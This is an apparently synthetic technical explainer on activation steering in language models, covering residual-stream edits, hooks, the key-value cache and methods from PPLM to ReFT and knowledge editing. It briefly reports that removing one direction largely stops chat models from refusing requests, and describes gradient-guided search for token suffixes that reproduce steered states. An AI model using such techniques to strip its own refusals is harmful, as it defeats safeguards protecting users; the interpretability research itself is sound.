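# Activation steering by editing the residual stream: how far an edit reaches and what else it changes

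## What a hidden representation is and how it is edited

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing one of its internal vectors, which are lists of numbers, while the model runs. The rest of the computation then uses the edited vector. The weights and the prompt stay the same. The best-known public demonstration is *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's engineers had strengthened an internal feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

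What such an edit does depends on where the altered vector goes next, so the model's ordinary computation has to come first.

### From tokens to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, $d$ is 1,600.

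These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Every layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block (often "MLP", for multilayer perceptron) works on each token position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

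$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Each token position has its own residual stream, which is the running total of the token's embedding and everything the blocks have added to it so far. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this view of the transformer throughout. The stream's value at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, written $h_i^{(\ell)}$, is the hidden representation, or hidden state, of that token at that layer.

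In a standard model, blocks pass information to one another, across layers and positions, only through the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. The stream is a natural place to intervene because later blocks compute from whatever it contains.

The two equations leave out a step. In modern models each block first normalises its input. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the $d$ numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

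$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{k} h_k^2}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each of the $d$ numbers. The block works on this normalised copy, but its output goes back onto the stream itself, which nothing rescales. The stream can therefore get longer with depth. In GPT-2-XL, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, found much smaller norms (vector lengths) in the early layers than in the later ones. For steering this means that the raw size of an edit tells very little. A vector of length 10 is as long as the whole state where the state has length 10, and a twentieth of it where the state has length 200.

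After the last layer $L$ the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole readout in one line:

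$$p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{(L)})\big)$$

A program then picks one token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw from the distribution. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The model processes the appended token exactly as if the user had typed it.

### Attention and the key-value cache

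Attention is the only step at which information moves from one token position to another. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head, learned matrices turn the normalised state at every position into three shorter vectors: a query $Q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $K_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $V_i = W_V h_i$. The output of the head at position $i$ is a weighted average of values:

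$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij} V_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(Q_i\cdot K_j/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\big(Q_i\cdot K_m/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The key of token $j$ helps to fix how much weight that token receives, and its value is what it contributes. If the scaled scores for two tokens are 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. A further matrix maps each head's output back to $d$ numbers, and the block adds the results of all heads to the stream. (Real models also build the order of the tokens into the computation, which the formula leaves out.)

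The sums run only over $j \le i$, so a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. An edit at the fifth token therefore cannot alter anything at the first four. Because later tokens cannot change an earlier token's keys and values, the program saves computation during generation by computing them once and storing them in the key-value cache. The cache holds an entry for every past token at every layer.

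Generation with a cache has two phases, which *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) describes from the standpoint of the people who run the servers. Prefill is the pass over the prompt. All its tokens are known in advance, so the model can process them in parallel and fill the cache for all of them. Decoding is the generation that follows, one token per step. In the notation of *PrefillShare* (2026), a forward pass takes some input $x$ and the existing cache $\mathcal C$, and returns a next token together with new cache entries:

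$$(y, \Delta\mathcal C) = \mathcal F_\theta(x, \mathcal C)$$

In prefill, $x$ is the whole prompt and the cache $\mathcal C$ is empty. In decoding, $x$ is only the token just generated, and $\mathcal C$ stores all the information retained from the earlier text.

A program can therefore edit hidden states during prefill, during decoding, or during both. It needs to edit a prompt token only once, during prefill, because the altered keys and values stay in the cache, where later tokens attend to them. To change the states of generated tokens directly, it has to apply the edit again at every decoding step.

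The popular inference engine vLLM can reuse cache entries between requests that begin with the same text. It finds these entries by hashing blocks of the input (*PrefixBench-H100*, 2026). An edit is not part of the input text, so a steered request could reuse entries from an unsteered one and run without its edit at those positions, unless the operator keeps steered and unsteered requests apart.

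### The edit itself

Formally, an in-place edit replaces a hidden state $h$ by a function of it, $h \leftarrow \Phi(h)$, and leaves the rest of the program alone. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced a family of methods that train such functions, specifies an intervention by three things: the function $\Phi$, a set $P$ of token positions, and a layer $\ell$. The edit happens immediately after layer $\ell$ has produced its output:

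$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow \Phi\big(h_i^{(\ell)}\big) \quad \text{for every } i \in P$$

The new value replaces the old one in the stream, and layer $\ell+1$ starts from it. The cached keys and values at that position in layers 1 to $\ell$ stay the same because they were already computed from unedited states. $\Phi$ is usually addition, $\Phi(h) = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a steering vector this way.

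The edit takes a few lines of code. PyTorch lets a programmer attach a function, called a forward hook, to any layer. It calls the function each time the layer finishes and passes on whatever the function returns.

```
def edit(layer, inputs, h):        # h: [batch, positions, d]
    if h.shape[1] > 1:             # prefill: many positions at once
        h[:, -1, :] += alpha * v   # last prompt token only
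    return h

hook = model.layers[15].register_forward_hook(edit)
text = model.generate(prompt)
hook.remove()                      # the model is as it was
```

During prefill, `h` has one row per prompt token. During decoding with a cache, it has only one row, for the newest token, so the condition in the second line limits the edit to the prompt. Removing that condition and adding the vector to every row would steer the full sequence. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steers the full sequence with hooks at three layers and adds the vector again at every decoding step.

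vLLM stores the latest block output and the residual as two separate tensors. The full residual stream is their sum, so the hook in *VERS* (2026) edits that sum. In mixture-of-experts layers, which contain several alternative feed-forward networks, the edit comes after the layer has combined the networks' outputs.

The strength $\alpha$ has no fixed meaning across papers. *Steering Awareness* (2025) edits the last prompt token at about two-thirds of the model's depth and leaves its vectors unnormalised, so the size of the edit depends on the length of the averaged vector as well as on $\alpha$. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, scale the direction to length 1, then multiply it by the average norm of the states at that layer and by a setting between 0.01 and 10. A setting of 1 therefore adds a vector as long as a typical state. The published code of *Steering Follows Geometry,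 Not Labels* (2026), a study of a speech model, also starts from a unit vector, but multiplies it by the layer's median norm and by an $\alpha$ that defaults to 0.30. According to the accompanying text, this scaling is meant to give $\alpha$ the same meaning at every depth, but the code also multiplies by $1 - \ell/31$, where $\ell$ is the layer number, which shrinks the edit as depth increases. At layer 15 the default adds about 15 per cent of the median norm, and at layer 31 it adds nothing.

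### How an edit differs from a prompt and from fine-tuning

A prompt also works through the residual stream, but it does so by adding tokens, each with its own states, keys and values that later tokens can attend to. An edit changes the state of a token that is already there. Turner and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by comparing a "weddings" vector in GPT-2-XL with the token "weddings" placed in front of each sentence. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. On sentences about weddings, both methods lowered perplexity by similar amounts, to 0.875 of its normal value with the vector and 0.890 with the token. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged, at 0.994 of its normal value, while the token raised it by 13 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that the vector simply acts as an extra word, but it does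 not show which method controls a model better, because a single word is a crude prompt.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a single training step can change all of them. The change applies to every input until someone restores the old weights, whereas an edit ends when the program removes the hook. Some edits are still equivalent to a weight change. Adding the same vector at every position has the same effect as adding a constant bias term to that layer, and Turner and colleagues compare steering vectors to "virtual bias terms". An edit at one chosen position has no such equivalent in the weights. *ReFT* lies between fine-tuning and editing, since it trains the parameters of $\Phi$ on examples but keeps the model's own weights frozen.

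### Measuring the effect

Researchers measure an edit's effects in three main ways. To check for the target behaviour, they usually have another language model, called a judge, grade the steered text. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the judge gives 0 to 2 points each for how well the text includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, 2 and 2 but scores 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. Scores from different papers seldom share a scale; Zhu and Zhu, for example, have their judge assign a single label, such as "safe" or "others". Perplexity is a proxy for fluency that takes less computation. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, often computed with a separate, unsteered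 model. Repetitive text can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict, so Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, also counts repeated three-word sequences. To check for lost abilities, researchers run the steered model on standard benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro for knowledge or MATH-500 for mathematics, and compare its accuracy with that of the unsteered model.

### An example

Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". Without steering, the model continued with "I'm sorry, I can't help you". To steer it, they ran the model on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" and recorded the hidden states at one layer. They subtracted the second sentence's states from the first's, position by position, without normalising the result. They then added a multiple of this difference to the residual stream at the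 first few tokens of the prompt. The steered model continued with "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season."

One sample picked for display cannot show how reliable the method is. Turner and colleagues also counted wedding-related words over many continuations. For this test they used a simpler vector, made from the single word "weddings" minus a blank, again unnormalised and with a strength of 1. At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of steered continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

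## The editing operations and the work that introduced them

Researchers had been changing the internal vectors of language models since at least 2019, before the wedding vector of 2023, and most of the operations in use in 2026 date from the five years after 2019. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, separates a steering method into two parts, finding out how the model represents a concept and using that to change the representation. The earliest methods did both at once, with an optimiser that searched for whatever change raised a score. Later methods work out a direction beforehand, so the edit itself is simple arithmetic. The results below come mostly from small models of their time, so they show how the methods developed rather than what steering achieves now.

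### Perturbations found by optimisation

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) wanted to control the topic or tone of text from a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 without retraining it. They paired GPT-2 with a small attribute model that estimates $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that a text $x$ has an attribute $a$. For a topic, the attribute model was a list of words, and its score was the log of the total probability that GPT-2 gave those words as the next token. For sentiment, it was a single-layer classifier.

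Their edit acts on the key-value cache. At each generation step the program computes the gradient of the attribute score, which is the rate at which the score changes with each number in the cache, and takes a step in that direction. Write $H$ for all the cached keys and values, $\Delta$ for the total change to them so far, and $g$ for the gradient of $\log p(a \mid H+\Delta)$ with respect to $\Delta$. One step is then

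$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how far the length of the gradient counts. The program takes 3 to 10 such steps, runs the model with the altered cache, samples one token, and starts again for the next. Dathathri and colleagues chose the cache because the earlier text affects later predictions only through it.

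Without further constraints, this procedure soon produces caches that score well with the attribute model but lead to bad text. So they added a penalty for moving the next-token distribution away from the unedited model's, and sampled from a weighted geometric mean of the edited and unedited distributions.

In the topic test, human annotators judged 420 passages per method across seven topics. Editing the cache raised the share of passages on topic from 11.1 to 46.9 per cent, while average fluency on a five-point scale fell from 3.60 to 3.39. Generating several unsteered passages and keeping the one with the best attribute score reached only 15.8 per cent. On sentiment, the edit did slightly worse than this selection method. The edit raised accuracy from 19.3 to 39.6 per cent and cut fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, while selection alone raised accuracy to 41.5 per cent. Combining the two raised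 accuracy to 73.7 per cent.

The topic experiments anticipated later steering in one respect, because words related to the topic became more likely even if they were not on the list. For example, a passage steered towards science contained "question" and "philosophers" before its first listed word, "laws". The edit had therefore changed something more general than the probabilities of the listed words. But it needed several backward passes through the network for every token, and it produced no reusable vector.

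Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, moved the optimisation out of the generation loop. They asked whether a single fixed vector could make a 12-layer GPT-2 with 117 million parameters produce one given sentence. For each sentence $x$ they started from a random vector $z$ and adjusted it by gradient ascent, with the weights frozen, to make the sentence as probable as possible:

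$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

They then gave the model only a start token, added $\hat z$ to its hidden states and decoded greedily. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with the target text on a scale from 0 to 100.

Adding the vector after the attention block of layer 6 gave a score of 100 when it was added at every step and 99.8 when it was added only at the first step. Even when added at every step, vectors optimised for the embeddings scored only 34.0, and vectors optimised for the point just before the unembedding scored 6.7.

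Adding a vector at a single position could determine a sentence of up to 128 tokens. This is closer to an upper limit than a typical case, because the optimiser fitted each vector to one exact sentence, whereas a vector for a general concept has to work in contexts it wasn't fitted to.

Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. At a multiple of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". In the opposite direction, the same multiple turned "the taste is excellent!" into a loop about a bitter taste, and only a multiple of 2 produced the fluent "the taste is unpleasant". This method is already a difference of means, but it uses optimised vectors instead of recorded hidden states.

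### Editing a state or a fact that the model represents

A board game offers a stricter test of an edit than a subject like "science", where it's hard to tell whether the edit has done exactly what it should. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer GPT on lists of legal moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the opposing discs that they enclose. The training data contained only the moves, not the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a hidden state as input, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe with a hidden layer of its own was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer, while a linear probe was wrong on at least 20 per cent at every layer.

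To test whether the model uses this information, they picked a square, defined an altered board $B'$ on which that square had a different state, and changed the hidden state until the probe reported $B'$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L\big(p_\theta(h), B'\big)}{\partial h}$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probe and $\mathcal L$ is a loss that is low when its prediction matches $B'$. They edited only the last token's state, at layer 4 and every later layer. They had to repeat the edit because later layers also take in information from earlier tokens, whose states still encode the old board. In one example, the edit flipped a disc at layer 5, but the disc was back to its old colour at layer 6.

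To score the edit, they took the model's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on $B'$, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 cases, the edit lowered the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the gradient steps were unnecessary. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the code for a black disc changes with every move. The earlier linear probe had failed because its labels were "black" and "white". With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, and its weights gave a direction for each state of each square.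 To flip a disc from the opponent's to the player's, Nanda and colleagues multiplied the "mine" direction for that square by a strength and added the result to the residual stream at every layer.

That addition reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method on the same test. Making an occupied square look empty left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. With the right description of the concept, adding a vector could replace optimisation. Other models also learn to represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found highly similar board features in all of them.

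Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, brought the idea to ordinary text with a method called REMEDI. It edits the state of a single token at a single layer, namely the last token of the name of some person or thing. Suppose the prompt is "John went to work at" and the edit should make John an oboist. The program runs the model on the phrase "plays the oboe", averages the hidden states of its tokens to get $h_{\text{attr}}$, and replaces the state at "John" by

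$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

For any given $h_{\text{attr}}$, the last two terms form a fixed vector, so the edit is an addition. This steering vector is computed from a text description using a learned matrix $W$ and offset $b$.

Hernandez and colleagues trained $W$ and $b$ through the frozen language model, using a loss with up to three parts. The first rewarded a high probability for a suitable completion, such as "the concert hall", and the second penalised the completion that the model had preferred before the edit. The third penalised changes in the model's predictions for the tokens between the name and the completion, since an editor could otherwise score well by making the model predict "the concert hall" everywhere. They trained on the output instead of using a probe's direction because a model can encode information without using it, and training on the output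 avoids directions that the model doesn't use.

In the first experiment, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, received one sentence from a person's biography and ranked 28 occupations. It ranked the correct occupation first in 55 per cent of cases, and in 71 per cent with a REMEDI edit at layer 12 computed from the same sentence. Without the biography in the prompt, accuracy was 5 per cent, and the edit alone raised it to 66 per cent, so a vector at one token could largely replace a sentence of context.

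The second experiment applied the edit at layer 1 and used CounterFact, a set of false statements for testing edits, such as the claim that the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays tennis.

| Method | New fact more probable than old | Facts about similar entities unaffected | Similarity of the entity's description to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact stated in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
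| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 24.8 |
| ROME (changes the weights) | 100.0 | 79.1 | 27.0 |

REMEDI scores 100.0 in the middle column largely because the program applies the edit only at the name of the chosen entity. The last column shows a side effect. When an edit gave the mathematician Leonhard Euler opera as his field, GPT-J called him a composer and also said he was born in Venice and trained in Rome. The edit did not specify Italy, but GPT-J added it because opera and Italy are associated in its training data.

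### Addition

By early 2023, then, adding a vector was an established edit, but getting the vector still took a trained probe, a trained matrix or an optimiser. Turner and colleagues did without all of these. Their method, activation addition, produced the wedding example. It needs only the hidden states of two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". If $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the two states at position $i$ just before the chosen layer, the edit is

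$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-})$$

for the first few positions of the user's prompt. They pad the shorter contrast prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, and they don't normalise the difference. The edit ends where the contrast prompts end, and everything after that comes from the model's ordinary computation on altered states.

The single-word "weddings" vector worked when added at the first layer of GPT-2-XL, worked best at layer 6, and became weaker at later layers. The success rate of over 90 per cent mentioned earlier comes from layer 6. Similar one-word vectors for other topics, at a strength of 2, made those topics 5 to 20 per cent more frequent, except for "art". The wedding result is therefore better than average.

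In a harder test, Turner and colleagues tried to steer larger models to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised the share of negative reviews that Llama 3 8B continued positively from 41.7 to 66.9 per cent, and the share of positive reviews it continued negatively from 13.8 to 26.8 per cent. It also raised the perplexity of the continuations, measured with a different model, from 6.1 to 15.2 for negative reviews and from 5.8 to 8.6 for positive ones. Steering reduced the average toxicity of the models' output only slightly, from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3.

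Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed a more selective form of addition at about the same time. They wanted models to give fewer false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They joined each question to true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head they trained a linear probe to tell true from false. Many heads were no better than chance, while the best one reached 83.3 per cent. They then edited only the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes. If $o^{(\ell,k)}$ is the output of head $k$ in layer $\ell$, before the matrix that maps it back to the residual stream, the edit is

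$$o^{(\ell,k)} \leftarrow o^{(\ell,k)} + \alpha\,\sigma^{(\ell,k)}\,\theta^{(\ell,k)}$$

The direction $\theta^{(\ell,k)}$ points from the mean output on false answers to the mean output on true ones, and $\sigma^{(\ell,k)}$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. A strength of 5 therefore shifts each edited head's output by five standard deviations, however large that head's outputs are. Because the mapping back to the stream is linear, the edits within a layer together add a constant vector to the stream, and the choice of heads only restricts which vectors are possible.

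The program repeats the edit for every generated token. On Alpaca, an early instruction-following version of Llama, the edit raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Non-answers such as "I have no comment" count as truthful, so Li and colleagues also had a judge model score how informative the answers were. They describe a trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness that depends on $\alpha$.

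*Representation Engineering* (2023) collected several such operations in one framework. Next to plain addition, $h \leftarrow h \pm v$, it includes a version whose sign depends on the state:

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{sign}(h^{\top}v)\,v$$

This operation pushes each state further in the direction it already leans, so it amplifies a distinction instead of moving every state toward the same side. The framework also offers a choice of vectors, including reading vectors and contrast vectors. A reading vector is fixed in advance. By default it is the first principal component of the differences between paired states, the direction along which those differences vary most. A contrast vector is computed by running two contrasting prompts on the current input, so it fits that input better but requires extra computation for each one.

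The form of addition that became standard is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024). A vector from one pair of prompts contains everything in which the two prompts differ, including accidents of wording. Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many pairs instead. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers, one showing a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one not. With the states at the answer token of pair $n$ written $h_n^{+}$ and $h_n^{-}$, the vector is

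$$v = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_n^{+}-h_n^{-}\big) = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n^{+} \;-\; \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n^{-}$$

The right-hand side is the difference of means, which also works for unpaired examples. Averaging cancels whatever varies at random between the examples, but not what correlates with the behaviour across the whole set. For example, if every sycophantic answer were also longer, the vector would encode length as well.

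Rimsky and colleagues added this vector at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. In their main experiment, adding it made Llama 2 chat models more likely to choose answers that showed the behaviour, and subtracting it made them less likely to. The effect carried over to free-text answers. This was a stronger test than GPT-2's continuations, because the models had already been trained as assistants and the vectors came from single answer letters.

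### Replacement

Instead of adding to a state, a program can discard it and insert another one:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{*}$$

where $h^{*}$ usually comes from a run on different text. Interpretability researchers had used this before to find out which states matter for an answer, as in causal tracing. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), used it to transfer a task. If a prompt contains a few examples such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo" and then a new country with an arrow, a language model will usually give the capital. Hendel and colleagues recorded the state at the final arrow at a middle layer. They then ran the model on another country and an arrow, without examples, and put the recorded state in place of the one at that arrow. The model often gave the right capital, although nothing in the prompt specified the task.

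The researchers recorded the state from a prompt that ended in a different query, because a state recorded from the same query could already have contained the answer. The model then had to apply the task from the inserted state to the new country, which later layers could still get from the country's earlier token through attention.

Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), built a vector similar to a task vector from attention head outputs. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, kept the few heads with the largest causal effect on the answer, and summed their averages. Papers often cite the two kinds of vector together, but they edit the last token's state differently. A function vector is added to the state, so the earlier content remains, while a task vector replaces it.

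### Projection

Removing a concept calls for another operation. Subtracting a fixed vector takes away too much from some states and too little from others. Projection first measures how much of the direction a state contains and then removes exactly that amount. With $\hat v$ for the direction scaled to length 1,

$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat v^{\top}h)\,\hat v$$

Projecting $\hat v$ out of any $h$ leaves a vector orthogonal to $\hat v$, and there is no steering strength to choose. *Representation Engineering* listed this operation in 2023. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) made it widely known by reporting that removing one direction from chat models' hidden states largely stops them from refusing requests. Arditi and colleagues computed the direction as a difference of means and removed it at every layer and position. After a projection at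 a single layer, later layers could write the same direction back into the stream.

A two-dimensional example shows how the three operations differ. Suppose the average state with some concept is $(4, 5)$ and the average without it is $(1, 1)$. The difference of means is $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The state $h = (4, 2)$ has a component of $4\times0.6 + 2\times0.8 = 4$ along $\hat v$ and 2 along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$.

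| Operation | Calculation | New state | Along $\hat v$ | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $(4, 2)$ | 4 | 2 |
| Addition of $5\hat v$ | $(4, 2) + (3, 4)$ | $(7, 6)$ | 9 | 2 |
| Projection | $(4, 2) - 4\,(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(1.6, -1.2)$ | 0 | 2 |
| Replacement by $(1, 3)$ | | $(1, 3)$ | 3 | −1 |

Addition and projection leave the perpendicular component, which in a real model spans the other few thousand dimensions, unchanged. Replacement changes that component, so the state at that position loses whatever it contained about the current text. An edit's strength depends on how the vector is scaled, so the same addition has a strength of 5 with the normalised vector and 1 with the raw one. The addition also lengthens the state from about 4.5 to 9.2, which is why some later methods scale the result back to its original length.

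### Clamping a feature

All these directions start from a concept that a researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without that choice. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few items from a long list of learned directions:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(h)\,d_j + e(h)$$

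ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each $f_j(h)$ is the activation of feature $j$, $d_j$ is the feature's direction, and $e(h)$ is the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training favours solutions in which nearly all activations are zero for any given token. After training, researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), trained such autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model by clamping, which means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value $c$. They kept the other features and the error term as they were. Substituting $c$ for $f_j(h)$ in the sum above gives

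$$h \leftarrow h + \big(c - f_j(h)\big)\,d_j$$

They applied clamping at every token position. *Golden Gate Claude* was the public version, with the bridge feature held at a value far above its normal range. Unlike addition, clamping adjusts the size of the edit to each token. It adds the full $c\,d_j$ where the feature is inactive and nothing where its activation is already $c$. Setting $c = 0$ switches the feature off, much like projection, but only to the extent that the encoder detects it.

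### Low-rank edits

*ReFT*, by Wu and colleagues, is the source of the in-place notation $h \leftarrow \Phi(h)$. Its main method, LoReFT, uses the function

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}\big(Wh + b - Rh\big)$$

The matrix $R$ has $r$ orthonormal rows of dimension $d$, with $r$ far smaller than $d$, so $Rh$ gives the coordinates of $h$ in the small subspace spanned by those rows. Since $RR^{\top}$ is the identity, multiplying the whole expression by $R$ gives $R\,\Phi(h) = Wh + b$. The edit replaces the coordinates $Rh$ with $Wh + b$, which depends on the state, and leaves the component of $h$ orthogonal to the subspace unchanged.

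Addition of a fixed vector, projection and replacement are all special cases of the formula. With $r = 1$ and $\hat v^{\top}$ as the only row of $R$, setting $W = R$ and $b = \alpha$ gives $h + \alpha\hat v$, which is addition, and setting both $W$ and $b$ to zero gives projection. Replacement needs $r = d$, the full space, with $W = 0$ and $b = Rh^{*}$. Clamping fits only at tokens where the feature is active, because the formula has no counterpart to the autoencoder's ReLU.

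In LoReFT, $R$, $W$ and $b$ are learned in training rather than set by hand. With $r = 4$ and $d = 4{,}096$, they contain 32,772 parameters per edited layer. Wu and colleagues edited several layers, but only at a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, so the edit happens entirely during prefill and affects the answer through the cache and the first prediction.

Knowledge editing has since moved towards learned maps of this kind. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, built on SAKE, which collects hidden states from prompts that express an old fact and from prompts that express the new one, then fits a map $m(h) = Ah + b$ from the first group to the second. SAKE applies the map at the last layer, and only when a detector finds that the prompt concerns the edited fact. To find a better place to edit, Cao and colleagues compared models before and after successful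 edits and measured how much each component contributed to the new answer. Attention in the middle and later layers contributed most. Their method, MEGA, therefore fits maps over a range of layers, for instance 15 to 40 in GPT-2-XL, after reducing the states to 512 dimensions.

On 120 CounterFact edits in GPT-2-XL, MEGA produced the new fact in 99 per cent of cases and ROME in 100 per cent. When the question was reworded, MEGA produced it in 93 per cent of cases and ROME in 80 per cent. MEGA's advantage was much larger when the prompt cast doubt on the new fact. On two such tests, MEGA kept the new fact every time, while ROME kept it in 36 and 7 per cent of cases. But MEGA's better-placed edit did not make the model better at reasoning from the new fact. On a second dataset, which tests the consequences of a changed fact, MEGA averaged 0.42 on Llama 2 7B, below ROME's 0.50.

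### Finding directions in 2025 and 2026

The difference of means is still a common default, although no one has shown it to be the best method. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, cites contradictory findings. Im and Li report that the difference of means outperforms other constructions, while Pres and colleagues argue that contrastive activation addition works less well than earlier papers suggested. Akar chose the difference of means because it is simple and no alternative offered a clear improvement. He judged sparse autoencoders harder to evaluate, with no clear advantage in comparable settings.

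He built his vector for answering in German the way people now build them. He took instructions and answers from a public dataset, paired each German version with its English counterpart, and recorded the residual stream at the second-to-last token of each answer. He then averaged the differences between the German and English recordings. He did this separately at four layers, mostly in the middle and later parts of the network, for each of four small models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

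The rest of the thesis brings optimisation back, but on the input side. Akar asks whether some string of ordinary tokens, appended to the user's prompt, can produce the same hidden states as the vector. He first adds the vector at a fixed set of positions $F$ between the prompt and the answer, and records the resulting states $\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}$ as targets. Then he searches for a suffix $s$ that minimises the squared distance to them over the chosen layers:

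$$\mathcal L(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i\in F}\big\lVert h_i^{(\ell)}(s) - \tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big\rVert^2$$

Tokens are discrete, so plain gradient descent doesn't work. The algorithm uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token of the suffix, tries a batch of single-token swaps, keeps the best and repeats. A variant optimises arbitrary embedding vectors instead of real tokens, which bounds how closely any suffix could match.

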